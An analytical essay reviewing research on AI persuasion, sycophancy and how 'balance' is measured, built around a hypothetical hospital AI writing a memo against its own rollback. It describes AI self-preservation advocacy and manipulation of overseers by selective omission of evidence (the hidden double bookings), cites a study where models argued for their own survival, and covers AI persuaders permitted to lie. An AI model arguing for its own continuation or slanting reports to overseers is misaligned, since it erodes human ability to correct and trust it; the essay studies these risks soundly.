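AI systems often show that they have understood an objection before arguing against it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 3,563 conversations from four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, one of them correct. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI system, which was told to argue for an assigned answer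 as persuasively as possible and was allowed to say false things.

The AI often persuaded participants even when it was wrong. In the third experiment, it argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had answered correctly with 95 percent confidence on average. Among participants who had not been told the right answers to their four earlier questions, the AI persuaded 48 percent if it had been wrong on all four and 38 percent if it had been right on all four, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had been told the right answers, it persuaded 21 percent if it had been wrong and 67 percent if it had been right. The hospital's managers are more like the participants who had not been told the right answers.

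The researchers then used another AI system to label each conversation for 14 features. One was whether the persuader acknowledged the other person's perspective, for instance by saying "I get why you'd think that, but...". AI persuaders did this more often when arguing for a false answer than for a true one, with an odds ratio of 1.68. At that ratio, if 50 percent of the conversations arguing for true answers contained an acknowledgement, about 63 percent of those arguing for false answers would.

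The questions had only two answers, so anyone who disagreed with a false answer was right and probably had better points to acknowledge. That could explain the pattern even if acknowledging those points was not a tactic for making false answers more persuasive.

Acknowledgement was also associated with failure to persuade. When the person had started out disagreeing, the odds that the AI would persuade them were 0.39 times as high in conversations with an acknowledgement as in those without one. A persuader is more likely to say "I see your point" to someone who keeps resisting, and such people are harder to persuade whatever the persuader says. The association is therefore not enough to conclude that acknowledging people's views puts them off.

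An invented example shows how misleading the correlation could be. Suppose that 100 people are stubborn and 100 are open-minded, and that acknowledging their view makes both groups easier to persuade:

| | Persuaded after an acknowledgement | Persuaded without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn people | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Open-minded people | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Everyone | 59 of 100 (59%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

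Acknowledgement helps with both groups, but it is associated with failure overall because the persuader uses it mostly on stubborn people. The odds ratio in this example is 0.36, close to the one Jones and colleagues found.

The analysis adjusted for people's initial confidence, but that isn't the same as how stubbornly they argued. When the features were analysed together, including whether the person disagreed or asked probing questions, the link between acknowledgement and failure was no longer statistically significant. Acknowledgement in the persuader's first message wasn't significantly linked to the outcome either. These results fit the idea that resistance causes both the acknowledgement and the failure, but they don't show that acknowledgement has no effect. Only an experiment that assigned acknowledgement at random could show whether it helps or harms the persuader.

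Even that experiment would not directly test a counterevidence rule, because an acknowledgement need not contain any evidence. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view from agreement and from substantive concession. A person can sound receptive while disagreeing strongly. If the hospital's system wrote "it is understandable that managers want the earlier version back", it would acknowledge their view without giving them any evidence. The fourteen clean months are counterevidence even if the memo states them coldly. Someone checking whether a system has obeyed the rule should look for whether the memo gives readers a fact that counts against the system's view.

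Jones and colleagues also use the word "concession" to mean that the persuader abandoned its assigned answer, which is much stronger than admitting a point. AI persuaders did this in 8 percent of the conversations in which they were assigned a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which the answer was true. Some false answers were apparently very hard to defend coherently. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model, GPT-5, and dropped the questions that had caused the most trouble, the AI never abandoned its answer. An overseer should not count on a system's argument failing just because its position is wrong.

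Jones and colleagues also labelled misleading statements that were technically true but pointed people towards the wrong answer, a form of selective disclosure. Such statements were associated with successful persuasion even when the researchers analysed the features together. However, only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one. The AI was allowed to lie, so it had little need to mislead with true statements, and we can infer little from the result about a system that must avoid falsehoods. The human coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature, and people enforcing a rule against misleading memos would probably also find it hard to agree.

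### How many claims the system makes

In experiments with AI systems, the quantity of information a system gives is the strongest predictor of how much it persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI systems. The researchers randomly assigned each system one of eight instructions. Systems told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more, and did better than systems told to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values.

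Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44 percent of the variation in how much the systems persuaded people. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

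That is a correlation between conditions that also differed in other ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a more direct test. Without limits, the AI replied almost instantly, wrote about 294 words per reply, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of elite human debaters' replies, it made about 12 claims and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points. This eliminated its lead over debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI.

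The limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But the limit did change people's impressions as one would expect if information was responsible. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

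The researchers suggest three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

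If a counterevidence rule required one opposing point, a system with 37 claims for its view could add one against it, and 37 of the 38 claims would still support its view. The rule might even increase the number of supporting claims, because the system can use new evidence to rebut the opposing point. In the hospital example, the system's reply to the fourteen clean months adds two facts about the number of theatres. This may be partly why refutational messages persuade slightly better than one-sided ones.

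### When fewer claims work as well

An experiment on conspiracy theories makes the number of claims seem less important. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI system then argued against the theory, using evidence that addressed those reasons. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

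Costello and colleagues call the AI's evidence "counterevidence" because it contradicted the participant's belief. It supported the AI's own position, so it was not counterevidence in the sense of the rule. The conversations were closer to the refutational form, except that the participant chose the objections the AI had to answer.

In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 participants, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

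| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The result for short replies is the most relevant to the claim that quantity drives persuasion. These replies contained about half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer claims (18 per conversation instead of 26), but were at least as persuasive.

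If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, eight fewer claims should have lowered the effect by about two and a half points. Instead, the estimated effect was 2.7 points higher after adjusting for people's initial beliefs, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The topic and scale were different, so this doesn't refute the political findings. But it suggests that a few claims that address a person's actual reasons can persuade as much as many claims. Costello and colleagues similarly suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount.

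A short memo can still be very persuasive under an overseer's length limit if the system has access to the managers' reasons for wanting a rollback. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, so a long conversation with the managers wouldn't be necessary either.

When the AI in these conversations was instructed only to inform people, it did much less to build rapport or find common ground, but it reduced belief by about as much. In a separate analysis of the first messages, more factual rebuttal was associated with larger changes in belief, whereas more rapport was not. This was a correlation, but together with the experimental result it gives some reason to doubt that polite acknowledgement contributes much to an AI system's persuasiveness. Flattery may be different, since the study by Jones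 and colleagues found that flattery in the persuader's first message was associated with successful persuasion.

### Telling people that the AI wants to persuade them

In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling readers that the system was trying to persuade them made no detectable difference. Such a disclosure is an alternative to a counterevidence rule that leaves readers to be careful on their own.

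However, the experiment could not rule out that the warning made people considerably harder to persuade. It could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more.

Costello and colleagues also gave only a general warning, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds. In the mock trial, the prosecutor's warning that made stealing thunder ineffective was about one particular admission. The AI also had nothing to gain from what participants concluded about a moon landing, whereas the hospital's system is arguing about its own future. The managers already know which side it is on, but they may not know which parts of its memo to distrust.

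AI persuaders may also achieve less outside a survey than these experiments suggest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation in a survey moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect. In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading does little to reduce the risk in the hospital case, because the managers must read the memo and will probably decide soon afterwards, while its effect is still strong.

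### AI systems as the audience

People who oversee AI systems increasingly use one system to check another's work. If the managers asked a second system to assess the memo, it would matter how opposing arguments affect that system.

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested five openly available models on 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion. Each model answered the questions first without any arguments and then after receiving three to seven arguments for one side. Each argument was a single plain sentence with no rhetorical devices. To allow for random variation, Cisneros-Velarde collected 50 answers to each question and used the most common one.

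The models often switched to the side the arguments supported. When asked directly for a yes or no, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10 percent of the questions without the arguments and to 43 percent after reading the arguments as a paragraph. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure rose from 13 percent to 60 percent. The arguments did not make any model agree less often, however the question was asked, but most of the unfavourable and neutral answers did not change.

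The models seem to have responded to the content of the arguments, rather than simply agreeing with whatever the user seemed to believe. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones that belonged to other questions, agreement fell back towards its original level in most settings. This is mildly reassuring, since a reader should respond to relevant reasons. But a careful reader should also ask what the other side would say, and the opposing arguments had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data.

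The experiment had no two-sided messages, so it can't show whether adding a counterpoint and rebutting it would persuade a model more. The five models are also much weaker than the best current systems. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their stated beliefs under sustained persuasion, so the problem also occurs outside lists of short arguments.

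An AI reviewer has one advantage over a busy manager because it can read the whole log of manual changes and compare it with the memo. It might then find the two double bookings that the nurses caught, but only if the overseers give it the log. A reviewer that receives only the memo has to judge the case from the facts the first system selected, as the managers do.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

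No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned overseers to receive one-sided, nonrefutational or refutational messages from an AI system arguing its own case, and then measured the accuracy of their beliefs. Existing studies have only some of these features. Xu and colleagues assigned the form of the message, but only labelled the source as an AI. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy, but let the AI choose how to handle objections. The self-preservation experiment had models argue for their own survival, but recorded what the models recommended and not how people responded.

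*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested a situation fairly close to the overseers'. In the trial, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some had a neutral agent that tried to help them, and others had one with a hidden aim. The agents with hidden aims swayed people's choices substantially, and giving such an agent established psychological tactics made little difference. But the trial did not compare ways of dealing with opposing arguments.

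Reviews of the field don't show how counterarguments affect AI persuasion either. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. They recorded the model, the topic and the length of each message, among other features, but not whether it mentioned opposing arguments. They found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive overall, but that result is now out of date.

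The missing experiment would need cases with a known right answer. The overseers should keep the AI system in service in half of them and replace it in the other half, but the system would argue for staying in service in every case. Each participant would read one form of memo, with the underlying records available, and the researchers would note what participants decided, how confident they were and which records they opened. Another group would see only the records, to show how well people do without the system's advice. Each form would need many different memos, so that the result didn't depend on the wording of one.

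The most important comparison is between cases where the system is good and cases where it is bad. If refutational memos made people more likely to keep the system in both, the counterevidence rule would mostly give the system another means of persuasion. If they helped people keep good systems and replace bad ones, the rule would improve their judgement. The researchers could also let the system choose its own counterpoint in some memos and have an independent person choose it in others, to measure how much harm comes from letting the system choose.

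Such an experiment would have to be large. About 1,200 people would be enough to detect an r of 0.08 between two forms of message, but detecting a difference of that size between the effect in good cases and the effect in bad ones takes about four times as many, or nearly 5,000 for each pair of forms. Most studies of sidedness have had far fewer people, but the political experiments with AI persuaders recruited about 16 times as many as one pair would need.

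## What balance can mean, and how it is measured in AI answers

A developer that wants balanced answers from an AI system has to decide what to measure, because "balance" has at least five meanings. The refutational memo about the rollback does well on some of them and badly on others.

| Meaning of balance | How the refutational memo does |
|---|---|
| The answer mentions both sides | It passes, because it mentions the earlier version's fourteen clean months. |
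| Each side gets weight in proportion to its evidence | It fails, because it leaves out the two double bookings that the nurses caught and the limited trial of the correction. |
| The system would treat the opposite case the same way | Nobody can tell from a single memo. |
| People on both sides approve of the answer | It might pass, but someone would have to ask the managers. |
| Readers end up with more accurate beliefs | It fails for a trusting manager who starts with no opinion. In the earlier example with odds, that manager could end up 92 percent confident in the current version, when the evidence supports 40 percent. |

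### Equal space and unequal evidence

A memo can mention the other side and still leave out most of its weight. In the example with odds, taking the logarithm of each factor gives weights that can be added. The three facts in favour of a rollback carry 54 percent of the total weight, and the two double bookings alone carry 30 percent. The refutational memo includes only one of the three facts, the fourteen clean months, which carries 3 percent.

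Real evidence rarely comes with such numbers, so people who want to be fair often give each side the same space. When the evidence is unequal, this creates false balance, which *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* describes as presenting a conflict as though the opposing sides had comparable standing when they don't. Readers who can't judge the evidence may reasonably infer from the equal treatment that the question is still open.

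The best-known example is news coverage of climate science. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) sampled stories about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that dealt with its causes, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35 percent covered both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what climate scientists were saying.

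Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters substitute balance for checking claims because they lack the time or expertise to check them. The hospital's managers might ask an AI system for both sides for the same reason.

The 53 percent figure is out of date, though people still cite it as current. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90 percent represented the science accurately and 150, or about 6 percent, were falsely balanced. The two studies covered different newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. False balance still occurs on newer subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, finds it in coverage of a US government announcement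 about the drug in September 2025.

The effect on readers seems to be real but fairly small. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans to estimate the level of scientific agreement that humans are causing global warming, which is about 97 percent. People who read no article estimated 69 percent on average. Those who read an article that quoted mainstream scientists and then contrarian ones estimated 64 percent, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The article had no clear effect on whether people accepted the science themselves.

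Telling people about the 97 percent agreement before they read the article had a much larger effect, and their average estimate was 86 percent. Some may have repeated the number they had just read. But Northwestern University (2022) describes a study in which emphasising the expert consensus also reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

Giving one side more speakers to show the weight of evidence may be less effective. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television discussion about a vaccine for a fictitious disease. Some saw three supporters and three opponents, while others saw five supporters and one opponent. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced the damage they did to viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests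 spoke. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce the damage, at least among the highly educated people in the study.

This suggests the hospital memo should state how much each point matters. A manager would probably learn more about how much the double bookings matter from "The two double bookings are the strongest evidence in these records" than from two extra paragraphs in favour of the earlier version.

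A rule that required equal space for counterevidence would create false balance whenever the evidence was lopsided. If the current version had caused forty double bookings and the system recommended a rollback, the system would still have to spend half its memo defending the current version. A rule that only requires a mention of the other side does less harm, but a manager who can't check the records may still take the mention as a sign that the decision is close.

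Researchers have begun to test AI answers for false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models discussed settled science when the user sounded sceptical. None shifted towards false balance, and a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. The choice of measure mattered, because an AI judge that scored false balance from 0 to 3 detected almost no change, while finer measures of the wording showed the shift in the Llama model.

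Instructions to be balanced can also be ambiguous. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tested an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, given to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. This is good advice if it means holding both sides to the same standard, but it produces false balance if the model gives both sides the same weight in its answer.

### The same treatment for the opposite case

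In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for bias in how a model treats opposing subjects. They point out that someone who hates cats isn't necessarily biased against cats if they hate all animals equally. By this standard, an AI system may take a strong position as long as it would treat the other side the same way.

The researchers chose 50 pairs of subjects with comparable positions on the American left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used five forms of request to ask each model to describe or argue how each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. This produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

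GPT-5.5 then scored the answers on two measures. For Sentiment Consistency, it compared the two answers in each pair using a list of 38 manipulation techniques in seven categories. The list includes false balance and many of the tactics of selection and emphasis in the hospital memos. A pair scored well if the answers used similar rhetoric about both subjects. For Helpfulness Consistency, GPT-5.5 graded each answer separately on how directly and fully it did what the user had asked.

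| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

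Newer models have overtaken these, but in May 2026 no leading model reached 50 percent on Sentiment Consistency. The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is somewhat misleading because the score is an average over all the answers. If a partly helpful answer counts half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same 50 percent as a model that partly helps both.

Phan and colleagues argue that each slanted choice may be defensible on its own, so the bias shows only in aggregate. In the hospital memo, "nobody has established the cause" is a fair remark about the clashing bookings. Suppose the overseers collected 20 memos, and in each the system raised a doubt like this about only one side's evidence. If the evidence on both sides is equally open to doubt, an unbiased system should doubt each side about ten times. If 17 of the doubts were about the case for a rollback, chance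 would be a poor explanation, even if the system could defend every one of them, since 20 flips of a fair coin produce 17 or more heads less than once in 700 attempts.

A model can easily score well on a measure of tone alone while telling the user very little. If it answers every political question by saying that there are views on both sides, adding caveats and declining to take a position, it treats both sides alike and scores well on Sentiment Consistency. Phan and colleagues say that training for this score alone pushes a model towards such answers.

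Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website had a similar effect. The model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two hardly changed.

Their training method rewards both neutrality and helpfulness. For each of about 500 prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. It then judged where the answers from the model being trained fell between those samples, and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by another for helpfulness, so a perfectly neutral answer earned little if it was evasive. On a second set of about 500 prompts, they rewarded helpfulness alone. This training produced the large improvement in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model.

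The midpoint between two slanted answers may not match the evidence, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any bias in the samples. They say the method targets only the points the two sides dispute, not those they agree on. The test also assumes that the subjects in each pair deserve similar treatment. If one politician had a much worse record than the other, an accurate writer would describe them differently and might lose points for it.

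The hospital's overseers could run a similar test by giving the system matching records in which the two versions had swapped places. The self-preservation experiment did this with replacement decisions, and many models failed. But a system could pass by treating both cases the same way and still leave the managers badly informed about each. For example, it might concede one trivial point and omit the log of manual changes whichever version it was defending.

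### Approval from people who disagree

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge an answer's neutrality by how much people on each side of an issue approve of it. They define the neutral answer as the one with "maximum equal approval". An answer qualifies only if no change could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers that qualify, the neutral one minimises |s₁ − s₂|, the gap between the two sides' approval scores. An answer that everyone disliked equally would have no gap, but it wouldn't qualify if another answer pleased both sides more.

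They tested this definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each participant gave their position on four of the issues and rated one AI answer about each. The answers were to 200 questions based on Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The table shows average approval for some of these answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

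| Answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides approved of Grok's usual answers almost equally, but on average both preferred the balanced ones. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, the balanced kind was the neutral answer on 60 percent of the issues, compared with 15 percent for the next best kind. On average, people's approval of balanced answers was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of answers that argued their own side.

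The drop in approval for balanced answers was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including a participant who wrote that school vouchers were a matter with "not two sides".

Approval suits disputes about values because evidence alone can't settle them. Two people may agree on every fact about a tax and still disagree about whether it is fair. Stray and colleagues appeal to John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know which side of a dispute they would be on might well want an answer that both sides could accept.

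Disputes over what ought to be done are easy to confuse with questions of fact. In measuring how newspapers covered proposals for action on global warming, Boykoff and Boykoff treated the need for immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that this mixes what the science says with what ought to be done. Menzner and Leidner similarly say that presenting both sides suits opinions and interpretations but becomes a problem when the facts are verifiable.

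The rollback involves both kinds of question. Whether one error caused all three double bookings is a question of fact. How much extra risk of a double booking the hospitals should accept for shorter waits is partly a question of values. If both cautious and impatient managers approved of a memo, it might be a good guide to how much risk to accept, but their approval wouldn't show that it was right about the cause.

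Stray and colleagues chose questions about values for this reason, and they accept that approval isn't the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. The experiment that compared AI persuaders with expert humans gives some reason for doubt, because people in it were bad at noticing inaccurate claims.

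Managers on both sides could also approve of a memo that left out the two double bookings, because none of the managers had heard about them. The nurses might object, but only if asked. The balanced answers in the study took no side, so their ratings don't show how people would respond to a memo that makes a recommendation.

### Accurate beliefs after lopsided advice

Stray and colleagues also point out that an AI system that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. If one side has the better evidence, a good answer should move people towards that side. Balance in this sense depends on what readers end up believing, and an answer that looks one-sided may still help them.

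Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and support what they already think. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with an AI system for a few minutes, and for others they decided alone.

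The researchers used another AI model to compare each conversation with a list of 201 considerations and count those the system had raised. On average, 62 percent of these supported the side the person already leaned toward. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that such advice would push people who leaned opposite ways further apart.

The gap between people's views shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The accuracy result is smaller but more relevant here, because people can converge on a mistake. Suppose one manager is 20 percent confident in the current version, another is 90 percent confident, and a memo moves both to 70 percent. They now agree, but if the evidence supports 40 percent, the first manager was closer to it before reading the memo.

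The researchers told another version of the system to be more sycophantic, and 77 percent of its considerations supported the user's leaning. With this version, people who leaned opposite ways ended up about as far apart as if they had decided alone. The experiment shows that somewhat lopsided advice can be better than none, but not that it is better than evenly split advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn useful facts from the system and allow for its tendency to agree with them. Some of their evidence fits this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, and conversations with more objective facts were associated with more convergence. These comparisons were exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the main result.

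The explanation is also only partly reassuring about the rollback memo. These users could adjust for a familiar slant, but the adjustment seemed to fail when the system was more sycophantic than usual. The hospital's managers know that the system is arguing to keep its own place, but they may not know how much it has left out.

Counting considerations is also a crude way to measure balance. It gives a remark that the earlier version's screens were easier to read the same weight as the two double bookings. A memo could raise three points for each side and still omit the most important one.

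### What a counterevidence rule can enforce directly

A counterevidence rule can directly enforce only one of the five meanings of balance, that the answer mentions both sides. Readers can check this from the memo alone, though they may disagree about whether an opposing point counts if the next clause dismisses it. To judge whether the memo gives each side its proper weight, they would need the hospital's records and enough expertise to interpret them. Testing for equal treatment requires a matching memo on the opposite case, and testing for approval requires a survey. Measuring accuracy requires a known answer, or at least a good estimate of what all the evidence supports, and overseers who had either would have little need for the memo.

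How often an AI system volunteers opposing arguments may be a poor guide to other kinds of balance, though a developer could easily report it. In a second test, Phan and colleagues measured even-handedness, meaning whether models treated requests from opposing political sides comparably. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 volunteered hedges or counterarguments in 27 and 30 percent of their answers, respectively, but DeepSeek scored 82 percent for even-handedness and Grok only 53 percent. Training raised Qwen3-14B's even-handedness from 82 to 98 percent, while the rate at which it volunteered opposing perspectives rose only from 39 to 43 percent of answers.

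## Rules that do more than require a counterpoint

A developer or overseer who wants to enforce any other kind of balance needs a rule that takes some choices away from the arguer. OpenAI has already written rules like this, and American drug companies and lawyers have worked under similar ones for decades.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for balanced perspectives by default and forbids it to manipulate its overseers. OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), names several of the tactics in the hospital memos. It says models must never steer users with an agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, emphasizing selectively or omitting viewpoints. When a topic has several perspectives, a model should present the strongest arguments for each and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. Under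 a separate honesty rule, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is lying by omission.

The hospital's system would break the honesty rule if it had read the log of manual changes and left out the two double bookings on purpose, but not if it had never opened the log. The instruction about proportion is also hard to apply when how widely an argument is accepted doesn't match the evidence for it. For example, none of the managers accepts the argument from the double bookings, because none has heard it.

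OpenAI treats objectivity and honesty as defaults that a business building on the model can change. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to these rules in the August 2026 update.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an outside audit in which other AI models graded 16 models' answers to 2,360 prompts. GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced these, and the manipulation rule mainly covers refusing to write manipulative content for other people. Still, a model's score for presenting several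 opinions apparently predicted its score for avoiding manipulation poorly.

### Fair balance in drug advertising

US regulations require prescription-drug advertisements to strike a "fair balance" between information about a drug's effectiveness and information about its side effects and contraindications (the circumstances in which people shouldn't take it). According to OMB.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement can fail this test by presenting the drug's effectiveness in greater "scope, depth, or detail" than its side effects and contraindications. The longer hospital memo has a similar imbalance, since it gives a percentage for the shorter waits but is vague about the double bookings.

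The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug's print advertisements to briefly summarise each risk on its approved label, so a company can't satisfy the rule just by admitting that its pills taste unpleasant. The company drafts the label, but the FDA must approve it before the drug goes on sale. By the time the company writes an advertisement, it therefore has little freedom left to choose the counterpoints.

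A television advertisement is too short to include a drug's full labelling. It must state the most important risks, and the company must make "adequate provision" for viewers to get the full labelling elsewhere, such as on a website. Ropes & Gray's *The Administration Targets Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025) explains that the regulations have included this option for more than 50 years and FDA guidance in 1997 described how broadcasters could use it. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) added a requirement to state the major risks in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner. Viewers may never look up the full labelling, and the US health department now calls adequate provision a loophole that lets companies "hide safety information".

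The evidence on how well the rule has worked is patchy, and much of it comes from people arguing about whether to tighten it. When the FDA announced a crackdown in September 2025, it cited a review in which every pharmaceutical post on social media highlighted a drug's benefits, but only 33 percent mentioned possible harms. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* traced those percentages to a 2015 study of posts from 2013. They may describe how companies behaved when social media was new, but they are weak evidence about advertisements today.

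The FDA also reported that 88 percent of advertisements for top-selling drugs came from individuals and organisations that did not follow its guidelines on fair balance. A strict rule for one channel may do little good if the persuasion moves to another. For example, the hospital's system could write a balanced memo and then make a one-sided case to a manager who asks it a quick question in chat.

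Enforcement has also varied a great deal. Kelley Drye's *FDA Announces Crackdown on Deceptive Drug Advertising* reports, citing the health department, that enforcement letters fell from more than 130 a year in the 1990s to three in 2023. The department blamed weak enforcement for the drop and sent thousands of letters in 2025, though better advertisements could also explain the drop. We can't tell from these figures whether people who saw balanced advertisements understood the risks better.

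The hospital could copy the most useful feature of the drug rule, a list of risks that somebody other than the advertiser has approved. Before any dispute, the managers, nurses and engineers could agree on the facts that every memo about an update must report. The list might include all double bookings, even those that staff fixed by hand, and the number of theatres in which engineers have tested each correction. The system could still word these facts to suit its case, and it wouldn't have to report a risk that nobody had thought to list.

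### The lawyer's duty to disclose

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer who knows of a legal authority that binds the court and directly contradicts the client's position must disclose it to the court if the opposing lawyer hasn't. The lawyer may then argue that an earlier case differs from the client's or was wrongly decided, so the result is usually a refutational message. The lawyer finds the contrary material, but the rule defines what counts, so conceding a point about a minor case doesn't satisfy it.

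This duty is easier to check than a duty to be balanced because court decisions are public. A judge who finds the missing case can ask why the lawyer didn't mention it. But the rule covers only authorities that the lawyer knows about, and lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether a case is "directly" adverse. Nearly all the lawyers in the 1972 survey said they would keep quiet about an adverse authority that the other side had missed. The survey is older than the Model Rules, but it suggests that putting such a duty in writing isn't enough to make lawyers follow it.

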